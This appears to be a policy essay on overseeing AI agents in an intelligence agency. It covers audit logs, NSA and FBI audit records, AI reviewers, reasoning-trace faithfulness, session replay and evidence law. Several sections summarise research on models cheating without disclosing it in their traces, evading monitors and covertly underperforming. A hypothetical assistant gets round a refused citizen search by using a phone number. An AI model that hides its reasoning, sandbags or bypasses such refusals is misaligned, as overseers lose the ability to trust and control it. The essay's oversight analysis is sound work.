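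The system also assumes that judges post their own orders honestly. Before anyone can make proofs, somebody has to generate public keys from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could later forge proofs of false statements that would pass every check, so an agency should never generate the keys alone. The researchers suggest that several institutions from different branches of government generate them together, which is safe if at least one institution destroys its part of the secret numbers.

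Software can prove compliance only with exact rules. The tested proofs show that two pieces of text are identical. If a lawyer had approved a search for "Anna Brandt" and Reed had searched for her phone number instead, the proof would fail even though the search was lawful, so approvals would need to list every identifier. More complicated comparisons are possible, but neither a proof nor the log can establish Reed's real purpose or show that the lawyer read a request before approving it.

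Somebody with a clearance therefore still has to open entries and read them, and the agency will worry about what that person might take away. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes *transparent decryption*, which could ease that worry. Several trustees hold parts of the decryption key, and their software uses them only after the request to open an entry has been logged, so nobody can read an entry in secret. The agency would know exactly which of its secrets an inspector had seen, so it would have less reason to refuse access to a whole compartment. It would also learn what the inspector was interested in, which is dangerous while an inquiry is under way. The access log should therefore go to another overseer first, and reach the agency only after the inquiry has secured its evidence.

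## Finding misconduct in the logs when nobody reports it

An inspector who can open the log still has to find the entries that show misconduct. With fewer people to report it, some inquiries will begin only if someone reads the records and notices something wrong. Public evidence from the NSA, the FBI and private companies gives a rough idea of how often that happens.

### Twelve cases at the NSA

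In 2013 Senator Charles Grassley asked the NSA how often its staff had deliberately misused its surveillance powers. The reply from the agency's inspector general, NSA OIG (2013), lists 12 substantiated cases since the start of 2003, most of them involving a spouse, a lover or an ex.

| How the case came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| An audit of search records | 4 |
| The employee admitted it, three times in connection with a polygraph test | 5 |
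| Another person reported it | 1 |
| The letter doesn't make this clear | 2 |

The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, counted only two cases that an audit or other internal check had clearly uncovered, but the letter mentions an audit in four cases. So records alone started a third of these inquiries, and possibly half.

The audits found misconduct quickly. One serviceman searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and a review found the searches four days later. Confessions could take much longer. In 2004 a civilian employee looked up his girlfriend's phone number and his own home number. The system blocked the search for his home number because it belonged to an American, much as the database blocked Reed's search for Anna Brandt. But the case only surfaced in 2011, when the man confessed before a polygraph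 test.

Auditing may also have improved over the period. Audits found four of the six cases in which the misuse clearly began in 2005 or later. They found none of the five that began earlier, unless one of the unclear cases counts.

People in an AI-staffed agency could still confess, because people would still give the instructions. The list is less reassuring about orders from the top, since all 12 cases concern individuals who broke the agency's rules for their own reasons. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records isn't on the list because the agency had court orders for it. The letter also leaves out misuse that nobody found. Even for the cases it includes, the agency's records were incomplete, and in two of them the NSA couldn't establish whether it had referred the matter to the Justice Department.

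### Audits of the FBI's searches

The FBI provides a much larger test. Under section 702, the government collects foreigners' communications, including their calls and emails with Americans. FBI staff may search these communications for a particular American only if they have specific facts suggesting the search will retrieve foreign intelligence. Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is separate from the FBI, check the search records.

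DOJ OIG's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes how Justice Department lawyers found a growing number of improper searches from about 2016. Later examples included a batch search for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, another for people arrested during the 2020 protests, and searches for members of Congress. DOJ OIG credits oversight with uncovering these problems, which is good evidence that reading records can start an inquiry without a whistleblower.

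In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's procedures, as its staff applied them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. It also complained that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the NSA, didn't make staff write down why they were searching for an American. The FBI responded with a drop-down menu of reasons, which the court doubted was good enough. In 2021 the FBI began requiring searchers to explain their reasons in their own words and stopped including section 702 data in ordinary searches by default. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

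| Year to November | FBI search terms for Americans | Share of reviewed searches that failed the legal standard |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Not stated |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% (April 2024 to April 2025) |
| 2025 | 7,413 | Not stated |

The figures for 2025 come from PCLOB, the privacy board with one remaining member. In the first year under the new law, the lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches labelled as concerning Americans and found 127 improper. Of these, 68 failed the legal standard: 37 contained typing errors, 13 ignored limits on the search, and 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. Most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval.

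The improvement seems real, but its size is uncertain. PCLOB points out that the earlier rates came from reviews of selected field offices, where one person could distort the result. Between December 2023 and May 2024 the overall error rate was 5.29%, and without one confused analyst it would have been 1.61%.

The lawyers could check every search partly because the number of searches had fallen so far. In the first half of 2021, one user's batch searches in a single cyber investigation made up nearly all of the total. AI agents would give every official something like that user's batch search tool, so an agency that adopts them should expect its search numbers to rise back towards 2021 levels.

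Even a check of "every" search covers only those that FBI staff have labelled as concerning Americans. When the lawyers reviewed about 11,000 searches labelled as concerning foreigners, they found that 66, or 0.6%, were about Americans. The government's fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a compliance rate of 98.9% and states that this rate applies to searches the FBI had identified as concerning Americans. In an AI-staffed agency, software should apply the label and overseers should test it, since a search with the wrong label is left out of the full audit.

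The audits have exposed far more carelessness than deliberate abuse. The FBI decided more than 800 cases of improper searching between June 2023 and November 2024. It found negligence in six and referred one employee for investigation of suspected intentional or reckless misconduct. These figures don't show whether deliberate abuse is rare at the FBI or whether audits of written reasons are poor at distinguishing it from honest work.

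The FBI's deputy director must approve any search for an American politician or journalist, but the FBI keeps no record of the requests that are rejected. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, told DOJ OIG that he had turned several down. DOJ OIG recommended keeping a record and suggested that a spreadsheet would do. The FBI declined, saying that it would take resources without protecting anyone's privacy. An overseer can therefore learn which politicians the FBI searched for, but not which others its staff asked to search for. Searches in the sensitive categories, which also include religious figures, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, and the FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied why.

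Auditing may also deter legitimate searches. Several witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties for improper searches, and might be avoiding searches they ought to run. Nobody has measured how often this happens. The alternative is to rely on people to report themselves. GAO (2026) found that the FBI does this for breaches of its rules on assessments, its lowest level of inquiry. The FBI acknowledged that self-reporting probably undercounts the breaches, but had not examined whether other tools could find more.

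### The search tool that left no record

The FBI's high compliance rate also leaves out an unknown number of searches that its system never recorded. The main search system had a "participants filter", which let staff pick out people who had communicated with a surveillance target and read those communications. The Justice Department's lawyers learned of the filter in about August 2024 and concluded that using it counted as a new search. When staff used it to pick out an American, the search should therefore have had a written reason, a lawyer's approval and an entry in the log. The system required none of these because its designers had not treated the filter as a search.

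The lawyers thought most uses of the filter would probably have met the legal standard, since it only narrowed a search that someone had already made. They couldn't check, because the system hadn't recorded those uses. The department reported the problem to the surveillance court and had the FBI switch the filter off in early 2025. The FBI turned it back on later that year, after changing the system to record each use.

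Reading the logs would not have exposed this gap. The lawyers have no access to the system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during office reviews and training, and they have found several troublesome features that way. If AI agents do the searching, the lawyers may have nobody to watch. An overseer could instead give an agent a harmless test job and check that every search it makes appears in the log.

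### The present state of section 702

Section 702 has lapsed, but the Congressional Research Service explains that surveillance under it can continue until March 2027 and that the surveillance court keeps its authority over that surveillance until then. After that, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

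*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reports that the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress in November to restore the law. Two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were also pushing for renewal before the new Congress meets, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to putting the renewal in a bill that Congress has to pass (Guariglia, 2026, *EFF to Congress*).

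The 2024 act set the duty to audit every FBI search for an American to expire by April 20, 2026, at the latest. The inspector general urged the Justice Department to keep checking every search after that, and the FBI promised to cooperate. Without a legal requirement, this very successful audit would depend on their willingness to continue it. A one-sentence provision in a renewal bill could extend the requirement.

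### How companies discover fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members about employees who defraud their employers. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases in 138 countries. Tips uncovered 43% of them, internal audits 14% and managers' reviews 13%. Document examination and automated monitoring each uncovered only about 5%.

Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees, the group that AI staffing reduces. Customers and suppliers, who can notice problems such as a wrong invoice, provided about a third. A secret agency has no close equivalent to them, because the people it watches usually don't know they are being watched. Anna Brandt, for example, can't tell that Reed has read a summary of her calls.

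The survey is biased towards cases that need an investigator. Each examiner reports on the largest fraud they have investigated, and only completed cases with an identified culprit count. The survey omits frauds that nobody found, as the NSA's list does, and most frauds that software stopped in the first week, before anyone needed to hire an examiner. Many companies also have no automated monitoring, which lowers monitoring's share of detections however well it works elsewhere. The survey therefore probably understates what a well-monitored log could find, but the error would have to be large for monitoring to find more frauds than tips do.

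Confessions account for about 1% of the survey's cases, compared with five of the NSA's 12. Polygraphs probably explain part of the difference, since American law bars most private employers from using them.

### How many entries someone has to read

Suppose that an agency's AI agents carry out a million sessions in a year, where a session is one job from instruction to result, and that 20 of them involve misconduct. An overseer has enough staff to read 10,000, picked at random. Each bad session has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

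1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%.

For a 95% chance, the overseer must read a fraction *f* of the log such that

1 − (1 − *f*)^20 = 0.95.

This gives *f* ≈ 0.139, or about 139,000 sessions. At ten minutes each, reading them would take 12 people about a year.

Random samples are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. At the FBI's 2021 failure rate of 9.4%, a sample of 100 searches would contain about nine bad ones. Samples also tend to catch misconduct that continues. If there were 20 bad sessions in every million and the agency ran a million a month, monthly samples of 10,000 would have a 91% chance of finding at least one within a year. But Reed searched for Brandt only once, so a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including that search.

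An overseer can find more misconduct by choosing which sessions to read than by sampling at random. Suppose that 2,000 of the million sessions contain a refusal followed soon afterwards by a successful search, and that 15 of the 20 bad sessions are among them. Reading those 2,000 would uncover all 15, while a random 2,000 would have about a 4% chance of including even one bad session. This method works only if the log records refusals and the overseer has thought of the pattern in advance. It would also miss the other five bad sessions, which may have nothing in common.

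Software could read all million. Suppose that an automated reviewer flags 99% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the proper ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bad sessions | About 20 | Probably none |
| 999,980 proper sessions | About 1,000 | About 999,000 |

Only about one alarm in 50 is real, even though the reviewer is right about nearly every session. A person who spends half an hour on each alarm can still check the year's 1,020 alarms in about three months. But if the agency ran a million sessions a day, the same work would occupy 64 people full-time.

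Reducing false alarms helps more than improving an already high catch rate. If the reviewer wrongly flagged only 0.01% of proper sessions, about one alarm in six would be real. The proportion matters because people who have just closed 49 false alarms may not check the fiftieth alarm carefully.

### AI reviewers and who runs them

Ordinary software can find a missing approval or a search that follows a refusal. An AI reviewer can also read the text and check whether the stated purpose fits what the agents did. In Reed's case, it could read the file for the leak inquiry he cited and report that Brandt's name appears nowhere in it. A human lawyer could do the same check but could not repeat it a million times.

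The FBI's auditing is still some way from this. Staff described its main search system to the inspector general as "antiquated" and "brittle", and its limits have kept the bureau from adding newer compliance technology. In 2023 the privacy board recommended that the FBI look into machine learning for audits. Congress later ordered a study of near-real-time monitoring, and the Director of National Intelligence delivered the study in July 2025. The FBI's internal auditors have commissioned a training tool that rates a proposed search as low, medium or high risk before anyone runs it.

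The tool's developers were also exploring machine learning to help staff write the justifications for their searches. This would save time but could weaken the audits. A clumsy explanation gives an auditor some evidence of what the searcher knew. If one AI system turns every explanation into acceptable legal prose and another reviews it, the second is mostly grading the first one's writing. The log should therefore keep the searcher's original words alongside any improved version.

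More fundamentally, a reviewer run by the agency inherits the agency's interests. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised an internal audit office at the FBI and specified that an assistant director should lead it. The inspector general found the office's staff diligent and competent, but by early 2025 its national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told the office that it would lose its assistant director and become part of another division. The FBI may have had good administrative reasons for the change, but it did not need the agreement of anyone outside the executive branch.

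An agency could weaken an AI reviewer even more easily, because it chooses the model, writes the instructions, decides which parts of the log the reviewer sees and sets the threshold for an alarm. It could also justify raising that threshold on the grounds that 98% of the alarms are false. If it told the reviewer to be more lenient towards the director's office, there would be fewer alarms, and the change would look like an efficiency gain.

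The overseer should therefore run its own reviewer on the outside copy of the log and receive the alarms before the agency does. The agency can keep a separate reviewer to catch honest mistakes early. It also makes sense to build the reviewer on a different company's model from the agents', because a reviewer built on the same model may share their blind spots and find the same bad decisions reasonable. Any change to either reviewer's instructions should go into the tamper-evident log.

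### Testing a reviewer with planted cases

An overseer can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting made-up cases in the logs, since nobody knows how much real misconduct there is. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags to see whether screeners notice.

The overseer would write fake sessions in which the rules are broken, using invented officials, citizens and case numbers, and mix them into the stream the reviewer reads. Before the test, it would publish a hash commitment to the list of fakes. Afterwards it would reveal the list and mark the fakes in the log. The commitment would prevent anyone from passing off a real violation as a test, and the marks would keep later investigators from wasting time on fakes.

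A reviewer that catches all 100 planted cases might still miss 3% of cases like them, because one with that miss rate would get a perfect score about one time in 20 (0.97^100 ≈ 5%). Supporting a claim that the reviewer catches 99% of such cases takes about 300 planted cases with no misses. The test also covers only the kinds of misconduct that the testers imagined. Inspectors who have investigated real abuses should write some of the cases, and the agency shouldn't see them beforehand.

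Two separate reviewers allow a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose that one finds 12 real violations and the other finds 10, with eight in common. The second reviewer found eight of the first one's 12, so it seems to catch about two thirds of violations. Its 10 would then be two thirds of the true total:

12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together they have found 14, so about one is still missing. The method assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. If both overlook the same kind of case, the estimate will be too low, which is another reason not to use two copies of one model.

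Planted cases can also test whether inspectors follow up. If the reviewer flags a fake violation attributed to the deputy director and no inspector opens the file within a month, the failure is in the follow-up, and better software won't fix it.

### Whether a searchable log can replace tips

Defenders of logs can reply that tips were never reliable, because they depended on someone seeing the misconduct, understanding it and risking a career to report it. The NSA's list of 12 cases supports this, since none clearly began with a colleague who noticed the searches. In the one case reported by another person, a woman suspected that an NSA employee was listening to her calls and told another government employee, who reported it. By then the NSA employee had been targeting women's phone numbers for about five years. A reviewer that read every log entry could have questioned his searches in the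 first week. Even if it had missed them, an inspector could have searched the same entries years later.

In the earlier example, ten potential witnesses had a 65% chance of exposing an abuse between them, and one alone had 10%. If log reviews independently detect a share *d* of abuses, the combined chance with one witness left is

1 − 0.9 × (1 − *d*).

To bring the combined chance back to 65%, *d* has to be about 61%. The NSA's audits found a third of the known cases, and using that as *d* gives a combined chance of only 40%. The true figure would be lower, because the count leaves out undiscovered cases. But a reviewer that caught 80% would raise the combined chance to 82%, well above the ten witnesses' 65%. For misconduct that breaks a clear rule and leaves a full record, the defenders of logs are probably right.

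Log reviews are less effective when the order comes from the top and has paperwork to support it. President Bush had authorised the NSA's warrantless wiretapping, so a reviewer that compared each search with its authorisation would have passed nearly all of them. The public learned of the programme because some officials doubted that the authorisation was lawful and talked to reporters. An AI reviewer could at least pick out authorisations that are new, unusually broad or unknown to any court. There should be few enough of these for a lawyer outside the agency to read every one.

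A tip can also make the log far more useful by narrowing an inspector's search. A report that "Reed knew things about Anna Brandt that he shouldn't have" reduces the number of sessions to check from a million to a handful. Agencies that adopt AI reviewers should therefore keep their hotlines and whistleblower protections, and extend them to contractors and vendors' engineers, who may be among the few outsiders to see the systems at work.

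Being able to search the logs again later is only useful if someone is responsible for doing it. Overseers could search old entries again whenever the reviewer improves or a court changes its reading of the rules. The Justice Department needed to search old entries when it decided that the participants filter counted as a search, but the FBI's system had kept no record of the filter's past use.

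## Replacing testimony: explanation, intent and questioning

Suppose an automated reviewer flags Reed's session, and an inspector reads in the log how he got round the refused search for Anna Brandt. The inspector wants to know why he did it. In an older agency, the inspector could also have asked the engineer who ran the query and the analysts who read the results, but here Reed is the only person to ask.

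### Reed's intent and the assistant's reasons

Whether Reed committed a crime depends largely on his intent, since American law punishes officials who intentionally carry out unauthorised electronic surveillance. The assistant can't commit a crime, but its reasons for acting still matter because they help show whether the agency installed software that gets round its own rules. An inquiry that confuses Reed's intent with the assistant's reasons could punish him for a software fault, or let him blame the software for his order.

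| | The AI did what the person asked | The AI went further than the person asked |
|---|---|---|
| The person meant to break the rule | The person is at fault | The person is at fault for the order, and the agency has to explain the rest |
| The person meant to obey the rule | The person misunderstood the rule, perhaps through poor training | Whoever chose, configured or approved the system is probably at fault |

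Courts often infer what people intended from what they did, and a log gives them a lot of evidence. Reed typed his second instruction two minutes after the assistant told him about the refusal. If he had asked a lawyer to approve searches for citizens 11 times that year, he knew the rule. An agency could require users to enter a reason before its software retries a blocked search, which would record Reed's explanation before he had a lawyer to help him write it.

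A log can't replace a subordinate who testifies against a superior. Reed can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. Prosecutors usually get around this by offering immunity to a junior participant, such as the engineer, but they can't do that if the only other participants were AI agents.

### What reasoning traces reveal

A model's reasoning trace can leave out something that changed the answer, even when it looks like a confession. The trace affects the answer because the model processes each word it has written before generating the next. But the model also does a great deal of calculation that never appears as text.

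Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. One of the six kinds of hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

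| Share of traces that mentioned the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds of hint | 25% | 39% |
| The "unauthorised access" hint | 41% | 19% |

Claude's traces were longer on average when they left out the hint (about 2,060 tokens, which are words or pieces of words) than when they mentioned it (1,440), so a longer trace was not a sign of honesty. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks that rewarded a known form of cheating. The models learned to cheat more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks fewer than 2% of their traces disclosed it.

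These figures are better than the earliest ones. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues biased two older models towards certain answers and found that only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the bias. Companies have since replaced the 2025 models too, so an agency should repeat the test on the exact version it uses.

For an inspector, a trace that omits something proves little. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that improper information influenced the assistant, and that a trace would mention such an influence 25% of the time. If the trace doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to

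0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5) ≈ 43%.

The same calculation makes an admission very valuable, provided that models rarely admit to influences that weren't there.

Traces are more reliable when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, repeated the hint test with hints too complicated to use without written steps, and the traces nearly always showed the model working through them. This is fairly encouraging for intelligence work, since a plan with many steps is hard to carry out without writing some of it down. But a simple bias, such as a tendency to believe senior officials, needs no written steps, so the trace may not show it.

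*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared two AI monitors looking for cheating in programming tasks. The monitor that could read the reasoning traces caught 95% of the cheating, while the one that saw only the actions caught 60%. However, a model trained not to mention cheating in its traces learned to keep cheating without mentioning it. An agency should therefore never train a model to produce more acceptable traces, and its contracts should forbid vendors from doing so.

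OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that a newer model had done worse work on some tasks without saying so. An inspector should therefore check the quality of the work itself, for example by giving the same task to a different model.

Even a trace that accurately reports the assistant's reasoning is poor evidence about Reed. If the assistant wrote "the user wants to avoid the citizen check", that was a guess based on the same two sentences the inspector can read in the log. The inspector may also not see the trace itself, because several AI companies have given customers only a summary written by another model.

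### Asking the model afterwards

The inspector could open the same model and ask why it searched for Brandt's phone number. It would probably answer fluently, but not from memory. A model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, don't change when someone uses it, so nothing from Reed's afternoon remains in them. Unless the software saved notes, the inspector has to paste in the log. The model reads it and writes a likely explanation, which a different company's model could do equally well.

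Models can be wrong about their own workings, even within a single conversation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one.

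There is some evidence of genuine self-knowledge, though it is patchy. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, artificially activated concepts inside models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. This ability doesn't help much with old sessions, because the internal activity that produced Reed's search no longer exists by the time the inspector asks about it.

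People also invent reasons. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected, which the researchers had secretly swapped in. They noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of cases, and otherwise often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. But a human witness can still remember who phoned and what the caller wanted, and risks prosecution for lying about it.

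An inspector can ask 500 fresh copies of a model the same question and vary the wording to see whether they are just agreeing with the questioner. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that monitors detected more when they could also read a model's reasoning about follow-up questions. The inspector should treat the answers as leads. If the model suggests that a line in its standing instructions encouraged it to retry blocked searches, the inspector can look for that line and test whether removing it changes the model's behavior.

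### Replaying the session

The best way to test such an explanation is *replay*, which means running the same model again on its logged inputs, unchanged or altered. No inquiry can do this with a person, who can't return to the state they were in that afternoon. It requires the agency to have kept more than the conversation:

| What to keep | Why replay needs it |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | A newer version may behave differently |
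| Standing instructions and saved memory | The same request can have a different effect under different instructions |
| Everything the model read, in order | Earlier text influences later choices |
| The results from every tool | The database has changed since, and a new search would intrude on Brandt again |
| Settings, including the starting value for random choices | They affect which words the software picks |
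| The software and type of chip that ran the model | They affect how the computer rounds numbers |

Agencies need to keep tool results but also have privacy reasons to delete them. If the agency keeps the instructions for 25 years but deletes the 212 calls and messages on the ordinary schedule, an inspector can still replay everything up to the search, but not the step in which the assistant wrote its summary, because the material it read is gone.

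### Why the same input can give different answers

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Recording the starting value for the random choices lets an inspector repeat them. The *temperature* setting controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token.

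Even then the output can vary, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds a second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. A busy server handles many users' requests together, and the number of requests in each batch can change the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely they can change which one the model picks, and everything after that point may then differ.

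Horace He, at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). He asked one model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When he rewrote the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

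The agency has to use such software for the original session as well as the replay, so it has to decide in advance to accept slower answers. It could reserve the slower mode for agents that can open citizens' data.

An inspector who can't reproduce an output exactly can still test the log by feeding its text to the preserved model and checking the probability the model assigns to each token. If the log contains a sentence the model would write about once in a billion tries, the agency probably used a different model or settings, or somebody else wrote the sentence. This test complements a check for alterations to the log because it can also expose text that was false when it was logged.

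### Changing one input to test a cause

Replay is most useful when the inspector changes one thing and leaves everything else alone. Suppose that Reed says the assistant would have tried the phone number anyway. The inspector restores the session to the moment after the refusal and runs it 200 times with each of three messages. The results here are invented:

| Message after the refusal | Runs that searched for the phone number |
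|---|---|
| "Use her phone number instead." | 198 of 200 |
| "Is there anything else you can do?" | 60 of 200 |
| "OK, leave it." | 0 of 200 |

Reed's sentence clearly made a difference. Compared with the vaguer message, it raised the rate from 30% to 99%. If it never discouraged a search that would otherwise have happened, the share of searches it was responsible for is

(0.99 − 0.30) / 0.99 ≈ 70%.

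The second row also counts against the agency, because its assistant got round a refusal in 30% of 200 runs when someone merely encouraged it. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The zero in the last row doesn't rule out occasional searches, since a true rate of up to 1.5% could still produce none in 200 runs.

The same method works on standing instructions, the official's rank, the target's name and reasoning traces. If an inspector deletes the supposed reason from a trace and the model still takes the same action every time, that reason probably wasn't necessary.

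An altered replay soon diverges from the log. If the assistant tries a search that it didn't make in the original run, the log has no result for it, so the inspector has to use an old copy of the database or make up a plausible reply. An artificial reply might also lead the model to recognise that it is being tested. A statement of research priorities agreed in Singapore (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists models' ability to recognise tests among the problems that safety evaluations need to overcome. An unaltered replay avoids this difficulty because the model receives exactly what it received the first time.

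Replay tests only the software, however many times the inspector runs it. It can establish that Reed's words caused the search, but not whether he knew he needed a lawyer.

### Losing the model

An agency may have a perfect log but no model to run it on. Under National Archives guidance issued in August 2026, AI software is a federal record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so much that the code is unique. Commercial software such as ChatGPT and Gemini is probably not a record, so records law does not require the agency to keep the version Reed used, and the vendor may retire it within a year or two. The June memorandum's push for the newest models makes this more likely.

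Storing every version of a model is easy. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so 20 versions a year would fit on one 20-terabyte hard drive. It is harder to get vendors to hand over the weights, which are their most valuable secret. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which helps but wouldn't bind a successor. An agency could require in its contract that the vendor deposit an encrypted copy of each version with an outside custodian, to be kept for as long as the agency must keep the matching logs. Customised versions need the same treatment, and the agency shouldn't rely on the records rules to decide how much customisation is "significant".

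### Records in court without a witness

Inspectors and congressional committees can read any records they like, but a court has to decide whether a jury may see the log. American courts normally exclude *hearsay*, a statement made outside the trial and offered as proof that it is true, because the person who made it isn't there to be cross-examined.

Under the *business-records exception* to the hearsay rule, a court can admit a record if someone with knowledge made it at about the time of the event, the organisation kept it as part of its regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice. A records custodian can establish these conditions in person or in a signed certificate. The other side can still object that the source or the circumstances make the record untrustworthy.

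Data that a machine generates by itself usually isn't hearsay, because the federal rule covers only statements by people. Whoever offers the data must still show that it is what they say it is. Since 2017, Rule 902(13) of the Federal Rules of Evidence has let a qualified person do this with a certificate about the process that produced the data. A companion rule covers copies, which experts usually check by comparing hashes. Such a certificate establishes authenticity but not reliability (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It can show that the database produced the refusal at 14:03, but the database could still have been wrong about who is a citizen.

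Reed's log contains several kinds of evidence, so a court might treat its entries differently:

| Entry | Likely treatment at Reed's trial | What his lawyer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| "Use her phone number instead" | Admissible against him as his own statement | Whether Reed typed it |
| The database's refusal | Machine data, with a certificate | Whether the software worked |
| A lawyer's approval in an earlier case | Business record | Whether the lawyer filled it in at the time |
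| The assistant's conclusion that Brandt was the source of a leak | Unsettled | Whether the model's reasoning was reliable |

In criminal trials, the Sixth Amendment also gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. The Supreme Court held in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009) that prosecutors couldn't rely on a laboratory's sworn certificates alone to prove a substance was cocaine, and had to make the analysts available for questioning. The Court distinguished ordinary business records, which organisations create to run their affairs, from records made for use at a trial.

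Reed's lawyer could argue that the agency keeps its tasking log precisely to catch people like Reed. A court would probably reject this argument, since the agency logs all of its work and almost none of it leads to a trial. But if an inspector wrote a report about the log once Reed was a suspect, the inspector would have to testify.

Prosecutors also can't avoid the problem by having an expert repeat an absent analyst's findings. The Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that telling the jury about such findings can violate the right to confrontation. Furman reports that lower courts disagree on whether an expert may even rely on them, and that most appear not to allow it. None of these cases settles what happens when the absent analyst is an AI model, which a defendant could never have questioned.

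### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 requires an expert witness's testimony to rest on enough data and on reliable methods, reliably applied, but a person who merely printed an AI model's conclusion may not have to meet that standard. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who notes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit.

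The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the expert standard to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments and testimony at two hearings, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Some commentators thought a rule was premature because there was no problem yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI output was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commentators thought the phrase "machine-generated" covered too much.

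The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the explanatory note, judges would consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An agency that preserved everything needed for replay would therefore have a much easier time in court.

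The note concedes that the inability to cross-examine an AI system is a concern. It suggests that an opponent could instead point to inconsistencies in the system's output. Running the system repeatedly on the same file is a good way to find them. If the assistant named Brandt as the source of the leak in only 110 of 200 runs, a jury ought to hear that.

The draft has gone no further. The committee decided on May 7 to study it more, and its parent committee sent it back in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needs the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut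 As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Utah and Ontario have moved faster. Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026) includes the state's own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, in force since March 6. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

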